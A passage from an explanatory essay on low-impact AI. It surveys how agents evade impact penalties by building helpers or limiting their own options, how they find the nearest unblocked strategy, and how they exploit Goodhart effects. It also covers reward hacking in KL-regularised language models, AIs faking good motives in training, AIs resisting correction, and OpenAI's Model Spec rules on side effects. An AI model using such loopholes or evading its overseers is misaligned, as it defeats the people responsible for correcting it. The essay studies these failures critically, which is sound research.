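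The ordinary inaction baseline restricts the helper somewhat. In one layout, the robot starts eight squares from the red button and pays a penalty if it comes any closer. The short route to the blue button passes the red one, so the robot would have to take a long detour. The helper can take the short route, because even when it is right next to the red button, the robot is still eight squares away and the robot's attainable utility hasn't risen. But the helper must not obey the robot. If the robot could shout "go south!" and have the helper press the red button, the robot's attainable utility would rise. The helper also can't press the red button itself without causing a penalty. Armstrong describes this as a change from "don't become able to do this" to "don't do this", which is a much weaker restriction on a machine that might be gathering power.

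A penalty on losing abilities still works when the robot uses a helper. Suppose the robot can make the helper mobile only by giving up its own legs. The robot can then no longer reach the red button, so it is penalised for the loss unless the helper will press the button on its orders. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it remains mostly effective. Attainable utility preservation penalises both losses and gains, but using a helper mostly defeats the penalty on gains, which was meant to keep the agent from seizing power.

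To satisfy both halves, the robot needs to keep its measured ability constant while its real influence grows. Armstrong compares this to carrying a bank card but very little cash. In his extreme case, a helper shuts the original robot in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the robot will never give. The helper is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions.

An agent can use this trick without a second machine. If a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by limiting its own options in advance. Armstrong's robot could disable its ability to turn, then roll straight past the red button without incurring a penalty, because it could no longer have turned towards the button. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building anything. They note that the older measure based on billions of variables doesn't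 have this weakness, since a change in air pressure counts no matter who causes it.

Armstrong demonstrated these tricks on grids with one auxiliary goal. With many goals, a helper would have to keep all the attainable utilities near their baselines at once, which is much harder. He expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to manage this, and observed that the agent only has to bring the penalty below what it would incur by doing the job itself. His extrapolation is plausible, but he didn't build a working example with hundreds of goals.

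In the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a reader tried removing the comparison with doing nothing, and found that the agent would try to stop people from becoming good at its auxiliary goals. The reader concluded that the formula can't distinguish a helper from a human being, and thought a robust measure would need to include a good deal of detail about its surroundings. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on his age and much else. Turner disagreed because he considered responsibility a distraction, and said that simple measures had already worked in more complex simulated worlds.

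The objection counts against Turner's formula but not the concept behind it. An agent that builds an unrestrained helper to do its work has gained power in any ordinary sense, but the formula measures only what the agent itself could attain. A designer who wanted to include helpers would have to define them, and Armstrong doubts that this is possible in general. A boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button does the same job as a helper, but it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had wanted something else.

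By the time of his September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner had become less hopeful about the formulas. In the discussion that followed, he defended his account of what low impact means, but wrote that he wasn't optimistic about building low-impact AIs by giving them explicit low-impact objectives. He still thought the approach was roughly right for small deployments, where a robot that made a mistake might drive to the wrong end of a warehouse instead of smashing the furniture.

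## The view that strong optimisation breaks informal safety concepts

Turner's doubts about explicit low-impact objectives fit a more general argument that Yudkowsky and Soares had already made at MIRI. People learn a concept such as "low impact" from ordinary cases, and a formula can match their judgements in all of those cases. But the plan that an optimiser ranks highest is often unusual, and nobody has checked that the formula still matches the concept for that plan.

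Soares compares this to computer security. A program may contain a dozen small flaws that would never cause trouble by accident, but an attacker can find them all and chain them together. An AI doesn't have to be hostile to do something similar, because a thorough search for high scores will also turn up strange combinations. He mentions Bird and Layzell's experiment, which used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. The program used the circuit tracks as a radio and replayed a signal from the testing equipment, without using the capacitor on the chip. Soares notes that this program was not very smart, and that it might have behaved as intended in a simulation.

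### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky proposes that the highest-scoring outcome is a weird extreme for most utility functions people might write or teach. His example is Bill Hibbard's early suggestion that designers could use pictures of smiling faces to train an AI to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of smiles, and smaller faces leave room for more.

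Vague instructions are a bigger problem when an AI optimises strongly. An AI that chose at random among things that look like smiles might sometimes choose a strange one, but an AI that maximises the number of smiles will reliably choose the smallest ones. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the wider class of failures, in which the best-scoring option is one that the designer never imagined.

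Minimising an impact penalty can also lead to extreme behaviour, because an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything on its expected course may receive a lower penalty than one that does nothing.

Yudkowsky adds that even a working impact penalty wouldn't prevent every edge instantiation, because some weird solutions have small effects. For example, an AI asked to make one patient smile could paint a smile on her face.

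### Nearest unblocked strategy

A designer can forbid a bad plan they foresee, but the AI may find another that the rule allows. In *Edge instantiation*, Mickey forbids his broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material, a crude limit on impact. The broom moves less than that itself but builds other agents, which build more agents that flood the workplace. Armstrong's robot found the same kind of loophole in a more sophisticated measure when it built a helper whose abilities didn't count as its own.

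Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why such loopholes keep appearing. If an AI ranks plan X first and the designer adds a penalty that excludes X, the new top-ranked plan may be the one most like X that escapes the penalty. The article imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. With more computing power, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It then turns to cocaine, to a new drug that isn't on the list of penalised drugs, to paying people to administer heroin, and to an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to harmless chores. Later, when it is too capable for them to edit, it discovers that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

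This pattern arises only when an AI searches for ways to reach a goal, the world offers too many options for anyone to list, and the goal doesn't capture exactly what people want. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so designers don't have to keep correcting a program that pursues a win. A low-impact AI would face too many options to check, and low impact has no such exact definition.

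Similarly, businesses may respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting the closest legal one. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, an early AI program, did something similar when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required players to keep part of their tonnage out of battle in ships that carried fuel. Eurisko's rules of thumb led to the idea of using warships for this purpose, and the organisers changed the rules.

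Arbital recommends restricting an AI to a conservative set of approved strategies, instead of allowing every strategy that isn't explicitly forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers having the AI learn from the patches. It might infer from the bans on heroin and cocaine that the programmers would also object to a new drug. Arbital's article expresses doubt that such examples would cover every dimension of what people value. In the discussion below it, a commenter called Paul accepted most of the argument, but took it as a reason not to build AIs that maximise explicit goals at all.

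### Context change

A context change happens when an AI gains new options or can search more widely, so that its best plans stop looking normal. The happiness AI went through several. Soares describes a similar change in people. Evolution selected human brains only for passing on genes. People came to want things that used to help them do this, but they now use birth control.

An impact measure that passed every test can still make mistakes on new options. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but wrongly gets a low impact score, and the designers test the measure on 1,000 plans chosen at random. They have about a 99.9% chance of finding no mistake. If the AI later searches ten million plans, it will find about ten of these harmful plans. If they also do the task slightly better than the safe plans, the AI will rank one of them first.

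A measure can also fail while the options stay the same, because the AI's model of the world becomes more detailed. For example, a cleaning robot's penalty might be the share of things in its model that a plan affects. At first the model contains forty pieces of furniture. Mopping moves two of them, for a penalty of 0.05, and knocking over the shelves moves twelve, for a penalty of 0.3. After an upgrade, the model also contains a billion grains of dust, and both plans disturb nearly all of them. Both penalties are now close to 1, the saturation that Yudkowsky feared, so the robot has almost no reason to avoid knocking over the shelves.

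Designers can repeat their tests after each upgrade, which is a reasonable answer if the upgrades are small and people can still correct the AI when a test fails. Retesting doesn't help if the first serious failure comes when the AI can already resist correction, as in the story about happiness.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018. The examples in this section apply them to measures of impact.

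The first version, *regressional* Goodhart, comes from ordinary measurement error. The measure probably underestimates the impact of the plan that scores lowest. If true impacts and errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of that plan's apparent advantage is error and half is real. Choosing the plan with the lowest score therefore still reduces impact on average, but by less than the scores suggest.

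*Extremal* Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it, is closer to edge instantiation. For example, everyday plans that change fewer things usually do less harm, but a plan that prevented all change would do harm by freezing the world.

In the *causal* version, the measure is normally correlated with the thing it stands for, but changing the measure doesn't change that thing. For example, a city might judge a construction robot's impact by the number of complaints from neighbours, and the robot could lower that number by cutting their telephone lines.

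*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else who knows the measure. If the city gives a contract to whichever company's plan has the lowest measured impact, a company has a reason to move its damage to places the formula doesn't cover.

Experiments with language models have shown the general pattern. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set up a "real" reward and a simpler substitute that agreed closely with it on a model's usual outputs, then optimised the substitute. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as roughly an upside-down parabola, with the real reward first rising and then falling as optimisation increased.

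### What the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that a decline of this kind is unavoidable under certain conditions. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and each has a lowest possible value. The designer gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score as far as resources allow.

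Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This outcome isn't necessarily bad, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or worse than any standard people might set. Under some further technical conditions, this holds, for example, when the value people get from the resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Then for any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually take people below it if at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. This is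 true whichever attributes the designer mentions and however the robot optimises them.

In an invented example, an AI runs a factory beside a river. The factory's output and the river's health each have a score, and the two scores can't add up to more than 100. For each score, people gain 1 point of value for every point above 50 and lose 3 for every point below it. The designer includes only output in the AI's objective.

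| Stage | Output | River | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | −80 |
| Some optimisation | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| More optimisation | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| River at its minimum | 200 | −100 | −300 |

The AI's score rises at every stage, but people do best at the second stage. After that, each extra point of output brings them a benefit of 1 and a harm of 3. With a minimum of −1,000 for the river, the final value would be −2,100. But if the river could never fall below 40, the AI would stop at an output of 60 and a value of −20, which is still better than the start.

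The theorem is therefore about an AI that optimises to the limit in a world where neglected things can become very bad. A weaker AI might stop near the second row, and its designer would conclude that the objective worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the loss can be avoided if the AI keeps every attribute left out of the objective exactly as it was. Any increase in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for people. In the example, the AI would leave the river at 60 and raise output to 40, which improves the value from −80 to −20. It would miss the better state at 50 and 50, because reaching it means taking something from the river.

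This is an argument for low impact, but it assumes the robot already has a way to achieve it. The attributes in the model are, by definition, the things people value. To hold them constant, the robot needs a list of them, and an attribute the designer forgot to put in the objective is likely to be missing from that list too. The robot can't hold everything constant instead, because every action changes something.

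The condition requires less than a full theory of human values, because the designer has to know which attributes matter but not how much each one matters. This is close to Armstrong's early hope for partial preferences. But the designer can ignore how much each attribute matters only if the attributes stay exactly constant, and a working robot has to be allowed small changes. Suppose a thousand unmentioned attributes are each at 50, and the robot may lower each by one point to raise output that is already above 50. People would lose 3,000 points of value and gain 1,000. To set safe limits, the designer would have to know what the changes are worth.

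Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that preserving a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. They also consider letting people revise the objective as the robot works. This guarantees improvement for a while if the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment, the robot doesn't waste resources, and the world changes slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can also hold everything else constant, repeated revisions lead to the best achievable state. With or without this ability, the robot must not stop people from revising its objective.

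### Optimising less

If moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation hurts, a designer might try to build an AI that stops early. Soares calls the problem of formalising "don't try too hard" *mild optimisation*. The simplest attempt is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, and Yudkowsky explains how it might choose an extreme one. If the part of the AI that suggests plans favours those that take less disk space, it could suggest "fill the room with water" because that might take less space to store than "add four buckets and shut down safely". The satisficer could also decide that the easiest way to get a good enough result is to build a maximiser.

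MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a more careful proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. She illustrates the problem with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, chooses at random from the better plans that ordinary behaviour might produce.

Let p(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour, such as that of a person doing the same job, would produce plan a. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score and takes plans from the top until their combined probability is q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to p(a). Each plan in this top group therefore has a probability of p(a)/q of being chosen, and every other plan has a probability of zero.

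Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is never negative. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour is

C = Σ p(a) c(a)

where the sum runs over all plans. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of p(a)c(a)/q over the top group only. Leaving out the other plans can't increase the sum, because none of them has negative harm. So

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ C/q

Suppose ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in a million and q is 1%. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most one time in 10,000, because 0.000001/0.01 is 0.0001. For example, if there are a million equally likely plans and one is disastrous, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 that score highest. Even if the disastrous plan scores highest, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it, whereas a maximiser would pick it every time.

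The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, however badly the designer wrote the objective. If an AI has to paint cars pink, the designer doesn't need a formula that ranks self-replicating paint below ordinary paint. People who paint cars almost never release self-replicating machines, so the quantilizer almost never will. Human preferences still enter through the record of what people do, which already reflects their care about vases and bystanders.

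The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most important is that ordinary behaviour is that safe in the AI's situation. One trader selling a share is harmless, but a million copies of an AI each selling one at the same moment could start the crash in Taylor's example. The guarantee also assumes that harm is never negative. If enormous benefits could cancel enormous harms in the average, C could be small even if the risk of disaster were high.

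The bound also applies only to a single choice. If an AI quantilizes each step of a plan separately, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by up to 1/q. With q at 1%, three steps can multiply it by a million, so a three-step disaster that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million times could become certain. To keep the original bound, the AI has to choose its whole course of action at once.

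A quantilizer is also limited in what it can achieve. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% will find such a plan at most once in ten thousand tries. Reducing q to one in a million would let the AI find the cure reliably, but the bound on the probability of disaster would then be 1, which is no protection. This makes quantilizers more suitable for doing familiar jobs well than for growing two strawberries identical down to the cellular level.

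### Staying close to a model of people

Developers of language models have used a related restraint, which Cohen and colleagues summarise as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". They first train a model to predict text, which makes it imitate the people who wrote the text. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model to earn more reward, often penalising it for moving too far from the original model, called the base policy.

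The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities for its actions and those of the base policy. The same formula gave every plan an infinite penalty when Armstrong and Levinstein used it to compare whole worlds. If the base policy would do something once in a million times and the agent does it every time, the divergence is the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 nats. A quantilizer with q at 1% has a divergence of only 4.6 nats.

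Cohen and colleagues show that this restraint can fail because the base policy is only a model of people. Suppose that a trusted person would never poison a reservoir, but the model assigns this a probability of 0.001 because its training data was too limited to rule it out. By the usual standard, the model is an excellent imitation, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats from the person to the model. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never would.

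Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that has predicted people well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens, then pursues the agent's reward almost perfectly. Since the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator must give the second some weight. If the second program is 20 bits longer, for example, its weight is about a millionth of the first's.

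The longer program resembles Goodman's "grue", because it agrees with all the evidence so far and then departs from it. A person would dismiss it, and a cautious predictor gives it very little weight. But a reward-seeking agent can wait for the new event and then act as the longer program predicts. The penalty for the switch is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long the agent goes on behaving that way. The theorem allows this even if the people in the training data would never have done anything similar.

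More data helps surprisingly little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real system can run the idealised imitator, so part of the argument was also tested on Mixtral, a language model described in a 2024 technical report. Each agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and a second copy of Mixtral served as the base policy. Each agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

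The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so silence on both sides reliably earned reward. The first few silences used up much of an agent's allowed divergence from the base policy. After that, the base policy itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit.

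A budget of 10 nats lets the agent favour behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts and preferred the base policy's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agents were silent for a larger share of their turns.

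The experiment is good evidence that a reward-seeking agent can amplify simple behaviour that its base policy considers unlikely. It is weaker evidence for the catastrophe in the theorem. Cohen and colleagues used six trained agents, after discarding a seventh for learning too little, and the harm was a teacher who seemed rude. They say the experiment did not test whether strategies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple.

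Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, which repaired one of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas, does worse here. Moving 1% of the agent's probability to a terrible action adds about the same distance whether people take that action occasionally or never. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed objective, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly.

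Quantilizers depend on the base policy in the same way. If people cause a disaster one time in a million, but an uncertain model of them puts the probability at one in a thousand, the bound on the chance of disaster when sampling from the top 1% of actions rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a more pessimistic imitator, based on the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the *lowest* probability any of them assigns. Suppose three models give opening a valve probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The imitator gives it 0, so an agent with a finite divergence budget can't open the valve. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If one of the models is correct, staying close to this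 imitator restrains the agent at least as much as staying close to the real person would.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to wait for a human answer, although an earlier theorem implies that it asks less and less often. Nobody could run the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation they would recommend where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that an agent can't reach the highest levels of performance if it avoids everything people might never do.

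The diagnosis applies to language models to the extent that their behaviour comes from the pursuit of reward rather than from imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's models are mostly nice because imitation supplies nearly all their abilities, and later training mainly selects among habits they already have. Training for success on tasks with checkable answers weakens this protection, because it rewards any behaviour that succeeds. The essay cites heavy users' reports that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors, which is suggestive evidence but not a controlled comparison. It predicts that over-literal failures will return in force with a future kind of AI that learns entirely from rewards written in code.

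## The view that an AI can learn what people mean by low impact

An AI that has learned to imitate people has also learned a good deal about what they mind. It might therefore recognise an unwelcome change without a formula for impact, as a new cleaner knows not to throw away the papers on a desk. On this view, designers should train the AI to predict which changes people would object to, rather than keep trying to define low impact.

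### The exchange on Arbital

Yudkowsky and a critic argued about whether an AI can learn what people mean by low impact in the discussion attached to *Low impact*. Surviving copies of the discussion omit the commenters' names. Yudkowsky's comments are identifiable because he replies as the article's author, and the critic is probably Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

The article contrasted an impact measure with a long list of bad effects that designers would have to teach the AI to avoid. The critic called this list a straw alternative and said a more realistic agent would avoid a change whenever it predicted that a person, if asked, would call it problematic. Designers would only have to give the agent enough information to predict people's answers.

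The critic then argued that such a learner should do at least as well as a hand-written measure. Suppose the agent can't learn the concept "important change", which depends on human values, but can learn the simpler concept "big change". If 1% of big changes are important, the agent can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner will predict at least that well, so it should provide any caution a designer could get from a measure of size.

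Suppose an agent loses 1 point for interrupting someone with a question and 1,000 points for making an important change without permission. If each big change has a 1% chance of being important, making one without asking has an expected loss of 10 points, so the agent asks about all of them, just as if it had a rule to flag every big change. Later it learns that people mind a rearranged stockroom only one time in 10,000. The expected loss falls to 0.1 points, so it stops asking about stockrooms, whereas an agent using a fixed measure of size would keep asking.

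The critic also had more practical reasons. Learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and it would fit existing AI systems without big design changes. Low impact also didn't seem to have a clean theoretical definition, partly because of the problems Yudkowsky himself had listed.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant a literal list, and that he worried the *teaching* would fail. He would have worried much less if there had been a simple, trainable concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, kept its meaning under strong optimisation, and still allowed "pivotal acts", large interventions meant to improve humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI.

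### Ten checkers

His first objection was about the number of false alarms. He imagined a team of ten people who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, or 40 detailed and 400 quick checks in total. If the AI flags a catastrophic act but ranks it 1,000th on its list of possibly catastrophic acts, nobody will check it that day.

To see how bad this could be, suppose the critic's 1% holds for a plan with 1,000 big changes, so 10 are important. If the AI can't tell which 10, the order of the list is arbitrary. Even if every check is perfect and nobody checks the same item twice, the team's 440 checks will find an average of 4.4 of the 10.

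If the AI waited and added nothing to the list, the team would still reach the 1,000th item on the third day. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if the AI acts before the checks are finished or the list grows by more than 440 items a day. A powerful AI with many projects could easily add items that fast, and making it wait for every check would give up much of its benefit.

If better predictions let the AI correctly dismiss 900 of the 1,000 changes as harmless, the team could check the rest in a day. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do this. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters to flag a huge number of harmless changes too, because a limited AI wouldn't have the information needed to tell them apart. This part of his case looks weaker now that language models have learned from so much of what people have written about what they want.

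A hand-written measure would also need people to check its output. Yudkowsky's article suggests, as a fallback, that a measure could sort a plan's effects by size and show the largest to the AI's operators. If the critic is right, that list would contain at least as many false alarms as the learner's list.

### What the learner has learned

The second objection was that nobody would know how the learned concept applies to new cases. The critic suggested two specific forms this problem could take. Designers might be able to write a measure that works in radically different situations where a learned one would fail. Or the AI might be able to learn a cautious rule but instead learn one that does better in simple environments and worse elsewhere.

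Yudkowsky's worry was mostly of the second kind. He thought that a powerful AI would almost inevitably cause disaster if its concepts were generalised from labelled examples without people understanding the generalisation. He also expected people to build limited AIs. Designers wouldn't want to make them intelligent enough for all this learning to be taken for granted, so he thought it made sense to work on low impact explicitly.

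The critic's argument about big changes doesn't resolve this. The 1% figure comes from plans people have already judged. The critic was thinking of a shift from a weak agent that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans, and the smarter agent might use some of that cleverness to make its plans *look* low-impact. Among such plans, the share of important changes could be far above 1%, and many of those changes might not look big. A hand-written measure has the same weakness, as seen with the nearest unblocked strategies, but its designers can at least read it.

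### Theorems about every utility function

Armstrong's yellow light suggests that learning can't work in general either, because for any action, some utility function rates it as a disaster. When he published this argument in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Rohin Shah replied that people all the time solve problems that are subject to "no-free-lunch" theorems, which prove that no method does well in every possible case. Shah's example was research on programming languages, which still gets decent results in most cases. For instance, no program can determine whether every other program will ever stop, but software tools can prove that many ordinary programs do.

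Shah suggested that an AI whose categories match real divisions in the world, one that "carves reality at the joints", probably won't treat a yellow light as worse than a nuclear war. Armstrong replied that the point of his post was that nobody can dismiss a utility function as unreasonable without at least partly defining "reasonable". Shah thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome without a formal definition, though not enough confidence to put the chance of failure below one in a billion.

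He defended corrigibility and similar ideas this way, but not impact measures, which he thought would either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the AI from doing anything useful. His reply therefore supports learning a concept from people more than it supports repairing the formulas.

The appeal to natural categories also works better against Armstrong's yellow light example than against his others. A convection current is as natural a category as a vase, so a robot can't work out which to protect from natural categories alone. It also needs evidence about people. A language model has plenty, since people write about broken vases as losses and hardly ever write that way about disrupted air currents.

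### Knowing and caring

An older argument holds that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also know what its instructions meant. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore criticised such scenarios in a 2014 paper. Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* explains Loosemore's criticism by imagining how programmers would have tested the AI.

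The programmers ask the AI to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, and write a sonnet. Then they ask whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the AI has to know that it wouldn't scan. Each request requires some knowledge of what the programmers intend. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean putting them on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

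Kaj Sotala had written for MIRI in support of the view Loosemore was attacking, but he accepted this criticism. He had also come to think that learning human concepts might be fairly easy. Even an algorithm trained only to recognise valid English sentences builds an internal picture of many regularities in the world. He still held the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn *and internalise* than most other concepts.

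He illustrates the difference with examples of people. An acquaintance with strong psychopathic traits believed until a rather late age that crying was a strategy for getting sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charming. Other people may behave decently only while someone can hold them to account, and stop when they gain power. Similarly, an AI might learn to avoid side effects because its testers reward it for doing so, and stop avoiding them once the testers can no longer reward it.

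Sotala notes that designers can't simply make the AI treat every rule as valuable in itself, because some rules ought to change. The invention of the aeroplane, for example, forced people to redefine land ownership.

The difference between knowing what people want and acting on it is clearest in an optimiser with a fixed objective. The broom in *Fantasia* could predict that Mickey would hate the flood, and the prediction still wouldn't change its plan unless his opinion affected its score. Loosemore's argument makes it unlikely that a capable AI would misunderstand "fill the cauldron and do nothing else", but the AI also has to be trained to act on what it understands.

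Training an AI to care about low impact may be easier if it already understands the concept. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith contrasts AI training with evolution, which Soares had used as a warning. Evolution couldn't make people care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" early, from human writing, so later training can use concepts they already have. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape what the models want, though he agrees that a model could know them without being motivated by them. Byrnes's claim that complicated norms take no more effort to instil than simple ones also depends on training turning this knowledge into motivation.

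### Motives that refuse

Carlsmith's essay is a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would leave a world worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that an AI's long-term goals would have to be almost exactly right if it were going to optimise the future as hard as it could. He thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions safely.

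For that purpose, the most important motives are those for rejecting certain actions. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with "rogue" behaviour, such as deceiving people or seizing power over them. An honest accountant can refuse to falsify a client's books without sharing the client's hopes for the company. Likewise, the AI needn't want the same future as its users, as long as it rejects the rogue options it actually encounters.

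This leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them, but people still find them reliable enough to use. Carlsmith thinks an AI's reasons for refusing could be similarly odd without being dangerous.

The distinction helps with some of the older failures of low impact. An AI whose goal is to minimize change in the world has a reason to spread across galaxies and hold everything still. An AI that refuses to make drastic changes would not do this, because spreading across galaxies is itself a drastic change. Such an AI also has no reason to stop others from changing things.

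But refusals don't cover everything that low impact was meant to cover. The AI running the chemical plant isn't deceiving anyone or seizing power when it releases toxic waste. To refuse the toxic reaction, it would have to recognise the waste as a serious harm, and that depends on how well it has learned what people mind.

Carlsmith lists several problems that his argument does not solve. An AI with even some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its scruples allow. It might fake good motives during training. Its refusals might not generalize to the first situation where failure would be catastrophic, and strange motives make this harder to predict. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusals could work in AIs of intermediate ability. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, and he wants any developers in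 that position to get out of it quickly.

### OpenAI's rules on side effects

Developers of language models now write down in ordinary language how they want their systems to treat side effects. OpenAI does this in its *Model Spec*, a public description of intended behaviour that it first published in 2024. The October 2025 version has a rule on acting within an agreed scope and another on controlling side effects.

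Under the first, the model and its user should share an understanding of which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before spending anything, the model proposes flights, a hotel near the meetings, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. It must then keep to this scope, even if going beyond it seems to benefit the user. Every scope has a time limit. The model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or create sub-agents unless its instructions explicitly allow it.

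Under the second rule, the model should keep side effects small within that scope, especially irreversible ones, and avoid "bad surprises". OpenAI defines these as lasting, unexpected harms from actions that the user might not have meant to permit. For example, if someone asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead and show which newsletters it plans to cancel.

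Several of these instructions deal with difficulties that defeated the formulas.

| Difficulty for a formula | OpenAI's instruction in 2025 | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Saying which changes count | Limit effects such as purchases, sent emails, deleted files and wider access to data | Which unlisted effects people would mind |
| Permitting the wanted effects | Agree on acceptable costs and effects beforehand | What an incomplete agreement permits |
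| Defining "reversible" | Prefer steps that are easy to undo, and make backups before the others | How close a restored version must be to the original |
| Counting the acts of helpers | Hold every sub-agent to the same scope and to any order to stop | Whether a program it sets running counts as a sub-agent |

The list of effects is a short written form of Armstrong's partial preferences. It suits an office computer, where most of the important changes involve money, messages, files and permissions, but it would be little help with a chemical plant. The last column lists the questions people had hoped a formula would settle.

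The rule also has no weight like μ. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the guidance on side effects as an example of a "decision rubric", a set of considerations that the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly and well.

OpenAI also recognises Yudkowsky's problem of overworked checkers. If the scope is so narrow that users must confirm every trivial step, they may start approving everything out of habit. The model therefore has to predict which questions are worth asking.

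On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The rule on side effects remains, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it has clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs.

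In 2025 the rule was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. It is now a user-level rule, which both can override with an explicit instruction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, although he relays the AI model Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

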